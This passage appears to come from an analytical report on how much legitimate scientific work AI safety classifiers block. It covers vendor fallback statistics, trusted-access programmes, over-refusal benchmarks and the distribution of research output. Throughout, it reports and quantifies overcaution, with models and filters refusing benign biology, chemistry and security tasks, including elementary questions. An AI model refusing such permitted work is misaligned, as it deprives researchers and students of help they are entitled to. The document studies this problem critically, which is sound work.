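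Anthropic described the same improvement differently when it released the next version of the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the classifier fires 85% less often on *benign* requests about *elementary* biology and medicine. The two statements have different denominators. If all biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%, the professional requests that remain blocked made up at most 15% of the fallbacks at launch. If only the fallbacks on elementary questions fell by 85%, and professional ones did not fall, the total fell by less than 85%.

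Either way, the percentage is a poor measure of the value the update restored. The table shows what could have happened to 1,000 fallbacks, using the values from the earlier worked example and an invented mix of requests.

| Type of request | Value of each | Fallbacks at launch | Fallbacks after the update | Value no longer affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday and educational | $1 | 990 | 140 | $850 |
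| Professional research | $10,000 | 10 | 10 | $0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 150 | $850 of $100,990 |

Here the update removes 85% of the fallbacks but less than 1% of the affected value. The real proportion may be much higher. A doctor's question about an unusual set of symptoms can be very important, and the update was meant to help with such questions. Millions of small improvements to people's understanding of their own health could also add up to more than the value given in the table. Measuring how far the update reduced the value-weighted loss would require separate fallback rates for patients, doctors and researchers.

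The figure also pools several products, so if most biology questions come through one app, a large improvement there could outweigh a small improvement everywhere else. The figure comes from tests that Anthropic ran before the announcement, so it does not reflect any change in what people asked after learning that the model would answer.

The cybersecurity figure for Fable 5.1 has similar problems. Anthropic first states that its newest safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", but later tells users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. These are different quantities, because an intervention can be a false positive or an intended block. Part of the reduction also comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 wasn't allowed to do. That change helps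 defenders but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

An average per session can also hide who benefits. If 99 of 100 sessions have no interventions and one, by a penetration tester, has 50, reducing the tester's interventions to 20 lowers the average by 60%. One session in 100 is still affected, and the tester probably still has to use another model. This is a realistic possibility because Fable 5.1 still redirects penetration testing, along with writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities. The 60% reduction is also relative, so it could mean a fall from 1% of requests to 0.4% or from 0.01% to 0.004%.

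For Fable 5.2, which followed in November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares test scores instead of giving a fallback rate. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research tasks for agents. Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable 5.2's safeguards intervened. This comparison is more useful than a count of fallbacks because it measures what users can get done. But when Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Fable 5.1, it reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points per model, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The gap is also an average over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't show the effect on a biologist who meets the safeguards on every task.

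The same page has some evidence on the loss fraction. In a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, a cheaper and generally weaker model, scored 82.6%. In a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, they scored 89.6% and 81.3%. If a flagged request went to a model this close in ability, the user might lose only a little of the request's value. However, Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without safeguards in both tests. The public version has its own classifiers, so a scientist whose request fell back to it might be refused again.

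### Trusted access as a form of weighting

Anthropic offers trusted access to professionals who remain blocked, which is the closest that developers come to weighting requests by value. Admitting a few hundred virologists barely changes a developer's overall flag rate but may prevent much of the loss of value. In the worked example with a million requests, removing the flags from researchers who send half of the research queries would reduce the share of requests affected from 0.103% to 0.101% and the share of value affected from 18.8% to 9.6%.

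The benefit depends on whom the developer admits and how soon. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a biology programme "in the coming weeks". It planned to start with a small number of researchers from various organisations in basic and applied life science. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos 5. The US government then temporarily withdrew both models in June. In late August, some 11 weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced in *Expanding support for scientists* that it had enrolled its first participants.

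This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It gives professionals safeguards designed for research and development and keeps all other safeguards in place. When Fable 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use the corresponding Mythos model, and enrolment was not yet open to scientists in general. By November, life science researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

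Flag rates and participant counts don't measure the harm from delay. Someone who joins the programme after 11 weeks has missed a fifth of the first year, even if the programme then works perfectly. A biologist who could first apply in November had waited about five months. Anthropic replaced the model twice in that time, and programmers had each new version on the day of its release.

Security professionals have found it somewhat easier to get access. Customers who already had Anthropic's previous restricted model through Project Glasswing, its programme for companies and groups that defend critical software, could switch to Mythos 5 on the first day. Anthropic had earlier extended that project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Others can use the Cyber Verification Program, which at first offered only Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards for defensive work. By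 November, its members could also apply for Mythos 5.2. The figure of 150 organisations again doesn't show how many people have access, how much they use the model, or how many others asked for access and did not get it.

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and Axios describes the company's approach to releasing its cyber models as similar to Anthropic's. A separate programme for biology, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, is for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The company reviews their governance and their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" who do beneficial work. That describes the problem more frankly than a small percentage would, but it doesn't indicate how many researchers are affected or how badly.

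These criteria select for institutions that a developer can check and hold responsible. That is sensible for reducing the probability of misuse, but it is only loosely related to the value of the work. A large drug company with a contract will usually qualify. Anthropic's early restriction to US organisations would have excluded a malaria laboratory in Kenya, and OpenAI's scheme excludes a small laboratory without a service agreement, however promising its research. If a few groups produce most of the value, excluding a handful of laboratories like these could lose more value than admitting a hundred average ones would add.

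Some of Anthropic's other programmes do select for the value of research. It offers laboratories at universities and nonprofit institutions up to $50,000 in credits for a single project, and a discounted plan that a principal investigator must apply for. But Anthropic noted in August that biologists and chemists on these plans would still be limited to Opus models, so they could ask more questions for the same money, but not of the model that might answer the hardest ones. *Rare disease research grants* describes an exception, in which projects likely to run into Anthropic's biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". There the company considers a project's purpose as well as who is behind it, which comes close to judging its value explicitly.

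### Scientists among the suspected cases

Vetting works only if the people who pass it are less likely to do harm. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists were behind its suspected cases of biological misuse. This is a problem for any programme that treats a scientific career as evidence of good intentions. Scientists also know how to act on a dangerous answer, so an answer they misuse will probably do more harm than one an amateur misuses.

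The finding is weaker evidence against trusted access than it first appears. These are suspected cases, and a company looking for suspicious biology will mostly find people who ask advanced questions, as scientists do in their work. More importantly, the finding doesn't show what share of scientists are dangerous. If 20 of the 200,000 scientists who use a model misused it, and no one else did, every case would involve a scientist, but only one in 10,000 of those scientists would be responsible.

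Whether a risk of one in 10,000 is low enough depends on the harm. Take the earlier example of a $10,000 research query, where a blocked user loses a quarter of the value, or $2,500. Suppose that one such query in 10,000 is malicious. By Elkan's rule, the developer should answer it if a misused answer would do $1 million of damage, since the threshold for blocking is then about one in 400. At $100 million, the threshold is one in 40,000 and the developer should block it. If vetting keeps out nine in ten of the malicious users and few of the others, the risk falls to about one in 100,000. The developer should then answer at $100 million of damage, but not at $1 billion, where the threshold is one in 400,000. Vetting would change the right decision only if the damage were between about $25 million and $250 million.

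## What tests by subject and difficulty show

An outsider can measure how often a safety classifier blocks different kinds of legitimate work without seeing the developer's traffic. In a stratified test, the tester chooses several groups of legitimate prompts in advance, sends them all to the system that customers use, and reports the share blocked in each group. A rare subject can have as many prompts as a common one, so a high block rate among graduate chemists isn't hidden by an overall average. Sharma and colleagues used this kind of test to compare easier and harder chemistry questions.

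Such tests grew out of benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency of models to refuse harmless requests. XSTest, the first, has 250 handwritten prompts that look unsafe but are safe. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. In the version documented in QCRI's *OR Bench*, a judge model labels each response as accepted or refused, and the score is the fraction accepted. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench's main result was that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more safe prompts. But these benchmarks cover general categories such as violence and unethical behaviour, so they give little information about research.

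### Outside evaluations of Fable 5

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, several organisations ran it through their usual benchmarks. Because the benchmarks covered different subjects, the results amounted to a stratified test of the classifiers. The evaluators had to decide how to score questions that Fable 5 refused. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, published two sets of scores, one with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and one counting every refusal as a failure. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported both kinds of score for some benchmarks, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks.

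| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Interventions scored as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index (overall) | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

In June, the choice of scoring method changed the overall index by 0.22 points, but it changed the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by almost 38 points. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on that test. The difference came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions. The refusal rate in biology and chemistry was probably higher, because GPQA also covers physics, which the classifiers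 don't target. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists only four benchmarks that the refusals mainly affected, which helps explain why the overall index hardly changed.

Each GPQA score is correct for a different group of customers. A programmer without a fallback gets the model that scores 55.56%, and someone using Anthropic's apps gets roughly the one that scores 93.18%. The higher score suggests that the loss fraction is close to zero on questions like these. However, the top ten models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) all score between 93% and 96%. A test this easy for current models can't measure how much a researcher loses when a weaker model answers a question that only the strongest could solve.

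Scores can differ more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions at the limit of expert knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), which evaluated Fable 5 for Anthropic before the model's release, recorded fallbacks on 9% of these questions and on about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly in science. Fable 5 still scored 53%, over 7 points more than Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, that lead must come from the other 91%. If Fable 5 would have had the same advantage on the flagged questions as on the rest, the fallbacks lowered its score by about 0.7 points.

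Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks that UC Berkeley researchers co-lead, gives a better idea of the loss fraction. Fable 5's classifiers diverted about 35% of tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were no harder for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% of all tasks. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 would probably have passed about 23% of the diverted tasks, so switching to Opus 4.8 lost roughly a quarter of the successes on them.

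That estimate is rough because version 1.1 has only 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. About 43 tasks make up 35% of that set, and a difference of 5 percentage points on those 43 is about two tasks.

Vals AI's results on SRE Bench show a larger gap, but they don't include a similar check. The classifiers intervened on 195 of 262 tasks. The two scores in the table imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), and 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback help were solved (16%). The difference may be because the fallback models are weaker, or because the classifiers flagged harder tasks.

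Anthropic also mixes the two scoring methods. When it released Fable 5.1, it gave the model a zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks where safeguards intervened, but let fallback models finish flagged tasks in its other benchmarks. Readers comparing published scores need to know which method each one uses.

The cybersecurity classifier evidently did not block every request on the subject. Endor Labs, a software security company, gave 200 security-related coding tasks to Fable 5 and saw no refusals.

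### What 15 questions can show

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small independent test designed to compare subjects. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8, used as a control, answered them all. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, the range of true block rates reasonably compatible with each result.

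| Subject | Questions blocked | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% |

These ranges are wide because 15 questions is a small sample. If the classifier blocks a fraction r of all questions in a subject, the probability that it blocks none of 15 random ones is (1 − r)^15. With r at 21.8%, that probability is 2.5%, the usual cutoff for each end of a 95% interval. Zero blocks in computer security are compatible with a true block rate of up to about 22%, which would be very disruptive for someone who works in the field. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,700 questions with no blocks.

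Small tests can detect very large differences, such as the one between high-school biology and mathematics, but they are much less reliable for smaller ones. The write-up highlights that Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but if the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample, so the uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

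The test does show that Fable 5 blocked very elementary questions. One asked about natural selection in giraffes, and another about the energy electrons release in the electron transport chain, part of how cells produce energy. Fable 5's classifier seems to have responded to the subject almost regardless of difficulty, as one would expect from Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, flagged hard chemistry far more often than easy chemistry.

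### RefusalBench and Youden's J

The MMLU test compares subjects, but its questions also differ in wording and difficulty. Weidener and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of biological risk by writing 141 prompts in 47 matched sets of three. Each set has the same protein-design task with three different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that some cancer drugs block (benign), to a target from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis (borderline), or to a toxin whose possession the US government regulates (dual-use).

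The researchers gave every prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026, before Fable 5 existed, and had three other AI models judge most of the responses. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Across all models, refusal rates were 20.0% on benign prompts, 33.6% on borderline ones and 41.8% on dual-use ones. The table shows results for seven of the models.

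| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
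| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Youden's J is the share of dangerous requests a system refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Here, Weidener and colleagues treat the dual-use prompts as dangerous and the benign ones as harmless. A perfect system scores 1. A system that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, because it doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Kimi K2.6 and Llama 3.3 are at opposite ends of the ranking by refusal rate, yet both have a J near 0. Grok 4.20 has the highest J but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Judging safety by refusal rate would put Kimi K2.6 first, even though it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones.

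J gives the same weight to a percentage point of missed dangerous requests as to a percentage point of blocked harmless ones, so Elkan's rule for comparing costs can favour a different system. In the earlier example, one research query in 10,000 is malicious and each blocked legitimate query loses $2,500. If RefusalBench's dual-use prompts stand in for the malicious queries, Opus 4.6 blocks 30 percentage points more of the legitimate queries than Grok 4.20 but misses 18 points fewer of the malicious ones. Opus 4.6 therefore has the lower expected cost, despite its lower J, if a misused answer would do more than about $41 million of damage.

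The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 depends less on such assumptions. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Opus 4.6 had already refused every dual-use prompt, so on this benchmark the change had drawbacks and no visible benefit. The change may have made Opus 4.7 better at catching disguised attacks, which RefusalBench does not test.

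J also depends on which prompts one thinks a model should refuse. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 further prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no legitimate research purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 if they replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation. Llama 3.3 had a low refusal rate on benign prompts, but it also refused only 1.3% of the explicitly harmful ones, so it provided almost no protection.

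The dual-use prompts, by contrast, describe legitimate research, and some scientists who send similar requests will be working on treatments. Each refusal counts as a success under J, but under the value-weighted loss it counts as an intended block that deprives a legitimate user of some value. A classifier can therefore have an excellent J and still destroy most of a model's value to virologists.

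Counting refusals also misses the value lost when a researcher gets an incomplete answer, such as half a protocol. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to another 64%.

The results by type of task are more directly relevant to value. On benign prompts about ordinary human proteins, Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 34% to design a binding protein, 48% to design a sequence and 84% to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the tasks in advance by how directly someone could use the output, and the models tended to refuse more often when the output was more directly usable. If such outputs are also worth more to researchers, the share of requests refused understates the share of value lost.

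### Published research and benign biology

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work closer to what biologists do. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies, most with data files attached. One is a request for peptides that would bind to a cobra toxin, which a scientist developing an antivenom might want. Another 46 tasks contain a concealed hazard that an agent can find only by analysing the data. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and read files.

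The agents refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, which would give them a negative J. Most refusals came from the developer's filter, a separate safety classifier that blocked tasks before the model could reason about them. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined only 4%.

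Wintermute and colleagues think the filters respond mainly to wording. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. The benchmark's design somewhat exaggerates this problem, because many routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", while the authors wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. They also say an ideal agent might refuse some routine tasks. The 74% therefore includes both false positives and intended blocks.

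Results on a third benchmark are more favourable. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed 542 biology prompts, 144 of which it thinks models should always answer. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on them. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 benign prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest (76.3%), and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their refusals clustered in topics close to dangerous ones, such as general virology and biosafety.

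Opus 4.7 refused 77% of benign prompts in RefusalBench and 21% in BioTIER. Both figures can be accurate because RefusalBench's prompts request detailed design protocols, while BioTIER's benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. A biology teacher would probably see a refusal rate closer to BioTIER's, and a protein engineer one closer to RefusalBench's.

Differences in the prompts may not explain the results for Kimi K2.6, however. It refused 92% of RefusalBench's benign prompts but answered about 98% or more of BioTIER's benign prompts and most of its dangerous ones. The two teams may have accessed the model through services with different filters, so a result for a named model may not apply to a customer who uses it through another provider.

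### When one refusal ends the task

Single-question benchmarks can understate how much refusals hurt people who use agents. Designing a protein may involve creating its basic shape, choosing a sequence and predicting whether the sequence will fold as intended, with each step using the result of the one before. If the model refuses at any step and there is no fallback, the whole task stops. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task.

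In RefusalBench, refusals by Anthropic's models add up quickly across the steps of a project, even for ordinary human proteins. The models refused 39% of requests to design a new protein, 48% of requests to design a sequence and 10% of requests to predict a structure. If refusals at the three steps were independent, only 28% of projects would get through all of them. If the same projects tended to trigger refusals at every step, up to 52% could finish.

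The classifier can also stop an agent after the agent has done much of the work. LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and recorded more than 10,000 runs. On its biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals were almost immediate. On its other benchmarks, most came after the analysis had begun, typically after the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In 40% of these later refusals, the model had opened a file in a format common in gene-expression research. A tester who sent only the opening request would have missed the later refusals and counted those tasks as answered.

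Fable 5.1 refused all of LatchBio's longest tasks and answered only 7 of 100 in one drug-development benchmark. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and rarely refused to write data-processing code. But it refused some analyses of the human genome, including analysis of how genetic variants affect a person's response to drugs. These results don't contradict Anthropic's large reduction in fallbacks on elementary biology, because LatchBio tested mostly professional work.

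Refusal rates also depended on the harness, the software used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of tasks in a harness called Pi and 16.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Opus 5, however, usually refused more in Claude Code than in Pi. A laboratory's choice of harness, which has nothing to do with biology, could therefore greatly change how much work it loses to refusals.

When agents direct other agents, a single blocked request can also stop the parent session, according to the MMLU write-up. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that a late refusal does not waste the work already done. With a fallback, the loss fraction for the task is closer to the quarter estimated from Agents' Last Exam than to 1. But if the fallback model makes a mistake in an early step, the mistake may affect every later step, even if Fable 5.1 could have done those steps perfectly.

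### From refusal rates to lost value

A developer can change its filters after a test without changing the model's name. Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier when it re-released Fable 5 after the temporary government withdrawal. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on a software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points, even though Opus 4.8 took over the blocked requests. Almost all of the loss came from diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by only 2 points on building connections between systems, and it hardly changed on a separate test of legal, banking and consulting tasks. The new classifier therefore seems to have mainly affected people who were debugging.

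Marshall and colleagues saw similar changes when they tested four models in May and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, while GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer and Grok 4.20 refused 12 points fewer. Refusal rates on benign prompts changed by only about 2 points. The June figures for Fable 5 are therefore evidence of how unevenly a classifier can affect different subjects, but they don't describe what a biologist would experience today.

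Many of the testers also have an interest in the results. Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, and Wintermute and colleagues mostly for American Wetware and LatchBio, all companies that would benefit if models refused less biology. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, one of the benchmark's authors describes using AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration". SecureBio exists to reduce biological risks, and several AI companies helped fund its BioTIER benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues say the funders had no role in the prompts or the analysis. The three companies' benchmarks show much more blocking of legitimate work than SecureBio's. These interests do not make the measurements wrong, but each team chose its own prompts, and that choice largely determines the average.

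Even a neutral team would have to decide how many prompts to write for each subject, and none of these benchmarks matches the proportions in real traffic. The 36% block rate in the MMLU test is high partly because half of the questions came from four subjects in biology, chemistry and medicine, where Fable 5 blocked 72% of questions.

The loss from that 72% block rate depends on how much of the total value these subjects hold. Suppose they make up 3% of real requests but hold 40% of the value. If the classifier blocked valuable and trivial questions equally often, it would affect 29% of the total value. With the loss fraction of about a quarter from Agents' Last Exam, the value-weighted loss would be around 7%. If the subjects held only 3% of the value, the loss would be about 0.5%. A stratified test can measure the block rate, but the share of value has to come from evidence about how research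 output is distributed.

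## How concentrated research output and AI use are

Nobody seems to have directly measured what research queries are worth. The closest evidence is about research output and AI use. Researchers have counted papers, citations and inventions for about a century, and developers have begun to report how people use AI.

### Papers per scientist

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, counted the papers of chemists and physicists. The number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one paper, so for every 100 authors with one paper there were about 25 with two and 11 with three. According to *Frequency and Rank Approaches to Research Production*, about 60% of authors had only one paper.

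Lotka's rule is a power law with a tail index of about 1, the value at which the theoretical average becomes infinite. The share of papers written by the top authors therefore depends on the maximum number of papers one author can write. The top 1% of authors write about 10% of the papers if that maximum is 30, 19% if it is 100, and 38% if it is 1,000. Lotka fitted the exponent for chemists using only the first 30 data points, so the rule is much better evidence about ordinary authors than about the most prolific ones.

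The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. With 100 authors, ten people would write half the papers. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) points out that this rule can't hold at every scale. Suppose 100 identical fields each have 100 authors and obey it. Ten people in each field, or 1,000 in total, then write half the papers. But applied to all 10,000 authors together, the rule predicts that only 100 people write half the papers.

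The rule gives an absurd result for science as a whole. The book chapter *Productivity of a scientist* cites an analysis of over 53 million authors and close to 90 million papers. The square root of 53 million is about 7,300, so for that many authors to have written half the papers, each would need more than 6,000, or one a week for over a century.

It also fails in single fields. O’Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, counted how many articles each researcher published in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The 17,480 virologists averaged 2.25 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.88. These two numbers limit how concentrated the articles can be. By the covariance formula given earlier, a fraction p of researchers can hold at most

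p + √(p(1 − p)) × standard deviation / mean

because a correlation can't exceed 1. The square root of 17,480 is 132, and 132 virologists could have held at most 12% of the total, far below Price's half. The top 1% held at most 14%. In none of the 54 fields could the top 1% have held more than 20%. These limits leave out everyone who published nothing in the five journals, and counting those people would make the field look more unequal.

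### Why multiplied factors produce a long tail

William Shockley studied publications and patents at large research laboratories in 1957 and found that individual productivity roughly followed a lognormal distribution. He suggested that a scientist must do several things well to publish a paper: find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write it up, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If output is the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

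Modest differences in ability can multiply into large differences in output, even though few people are much better at everything. If output is the product of many independent abilities, it follows the lognormal distribution described earlier, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Suppose the logarithm of each ability has a standard deviation of 0.4, so that someone one standard deviation above the typical person is about 1.5 times as good. With eight independent abilities, the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √8, or 1.13, and the top 1% of scientists produce about 12% of the papers.

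The abilities probably aren't independent, since someone who recognises good problems may also recognise good results. If every pair had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would rise to about 2 and the top 1% would produce 37% of the output. Modest correlations can therefore triple the top share even if each skill varies no more between people than before.

Price's *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* offers a different explanation, in which past success makes further success more likely. A scientist with several papers finds it easier to publish the next one, and a paper with many citations attracts more. The theory covers both Lotka's rule and citation counts. This process could produce large differences among people who started with equal ability, so a long tail does not by itself show that the top scientists are unusually talented.

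### The dispute over individual performance

O'Boyle and Aguinis wanted to overturn the assumption in management research that performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and fitted a bell curve and a power law to each. The power law fitted better in all 54 research fields. In agriculture, a bell curve would have put about 35 of the 25,006 researchers at ten or more articles, but 460 had that many.

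This is strong evidence against the bell curve but weak evidence for the power law. Almost any skewed distribution would have fit better than a bell curve, because the count can't fall below one and is usually one or two.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the measures may have created the extreme skew. They listed seven conditions for a measure of job performance, including that it reflect behaviour and combine several behaviours. Measures that met these conditions gave distributions much closer to a bell curve.

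A skewed chart is not enough to show that a few people hold much of the total, because the skew can come from who gets into the sample. Marritt's *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* explains that Beck and colleagues showed that sampling only the upper tail of a bell curve gives skewed data. For example, most people with an IQ above 130 are only slightly above it, and a few are far above. A chart of their scores would slope down like a power law, but the top 1% of the group would hold little more than 1% of its IQ points.

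Competition for scarce space in a field's top five journals may also make article counts exaggerate differences in the quality of the work. mathbabe's *If you redefine “performance,” magical things happen* (2015) introduces its criticism with a thought experiment about driven, talented people competing for the same thing. If 1,000 equally able people compete for ten prizes, 1% of them win everything.

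These objections matter less for measuring the cost of a safety classifier than for setting salaries. A blocked user loses results, so the distribution of results is the relevant one, even if luck and competition made results more unequal than behaviour. But Beck and colleagues' point about sampling still applies, because estimating how much a model's users would lose requires data on all of them, including those who never publish in a leading journal.

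In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) reanalyzed much the same data as O'Boyle and Aguinis, comparing seven distributions on 229 samples. A pure power law was the likely best description of only 2% of the samples, and a lognormal of 6%. For 75%, the best was either an exponential distribution or a power law with an exponential cutoff, which follows a power law at first and then falls off faster. Joo and colleagues' explanation is that some people produce results at a higher steady rate than others, with diminishing returns for the fastest.

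Joo and colleagues classified 34 of the 54 research fields as power laws with a cutoff, including virology and pharmacology. They classified nine as lognormal, including genetics, and three as pure power laws. However, these results depend heavily on how they broke ties. The statistical comparison alone identified a single best fit in only 13 fields, and in nine of those it was the lognormal. For most of the rest, they used a rule that favors distributions with fewer possible shapes, which puts the lognormal at a disadvantage. They defend the procedure with simulated data, on which it identified the true distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without that rule. Even so, the real data aren't enough to reliably distinguish a lognormal from a power law with a cutoff in most fields.

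Adding a cutoff to a power law can make output much less concentrated. In Joo and colleagues' illustration, the top 10% of performers produce 99.5% of the output under a very heavy power law, 92% with a weak cutoff, and 64% with a stronger one.

### Why power-law fits often fail

Researchers have traditionally looked for power laws by plotting how often each value occurs, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. A power law appears as a straight line whose slope gives the exponent. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tested this method on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. That exponent is one higher than the tail index used here, so the true tail index was 1.5. Fitting a line to a simple histogram gave a tail index of about 0.5.

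A researcher who used the line to estimate the value lost to a classifier could conclude that a single query held almost all the value, when the top 1% of queries held only 22%. Clauset and colleagues instead recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. On whole numbers like paper counts, this method recovered the true exponent almost exactly.

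A good estimate of the exponent still doesn't show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues examined 24 datasets that people had described as power laws, and firmly rejected the power law in seven. The power law fitted well and every alternative fitted badly in only one dataset, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*. A lognormal was as plausible as a power law in the two datasets on research, which covered papers per mathematician and citations per paper. In *Power laws in citation distributions*, Brzezinski (2014) used a larger set of citation data, for papers published between 1998 and 2002, and rejected the power law in around half of the scientific fields.

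Even where a power law fits, it may cover very few cases. Clauset and colleagues' fit for citations, which has a tail index of 2.16, covers only papers with at least 160 citations, or 3,455 of 415,229. Applying the top-share formula to all the papers, which would be a mistake, gives those 3,455 (0.8% of the total) about 8% of the citations. The fitted tail and the overall average of 16 citations per paper imply that they held about 15%. The formula gives only about half that share because it reflects differences among highly cited papers and ignores the much larger gap between them and ordinary papers.

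Research output can be highly concentrated even if it doesn't follow a power law, because a lognormal distribution can be just as concentrated. Its top 1% hold 9% of the total if the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, and 20% if it is 1.5.

### From papers to citations to economic value

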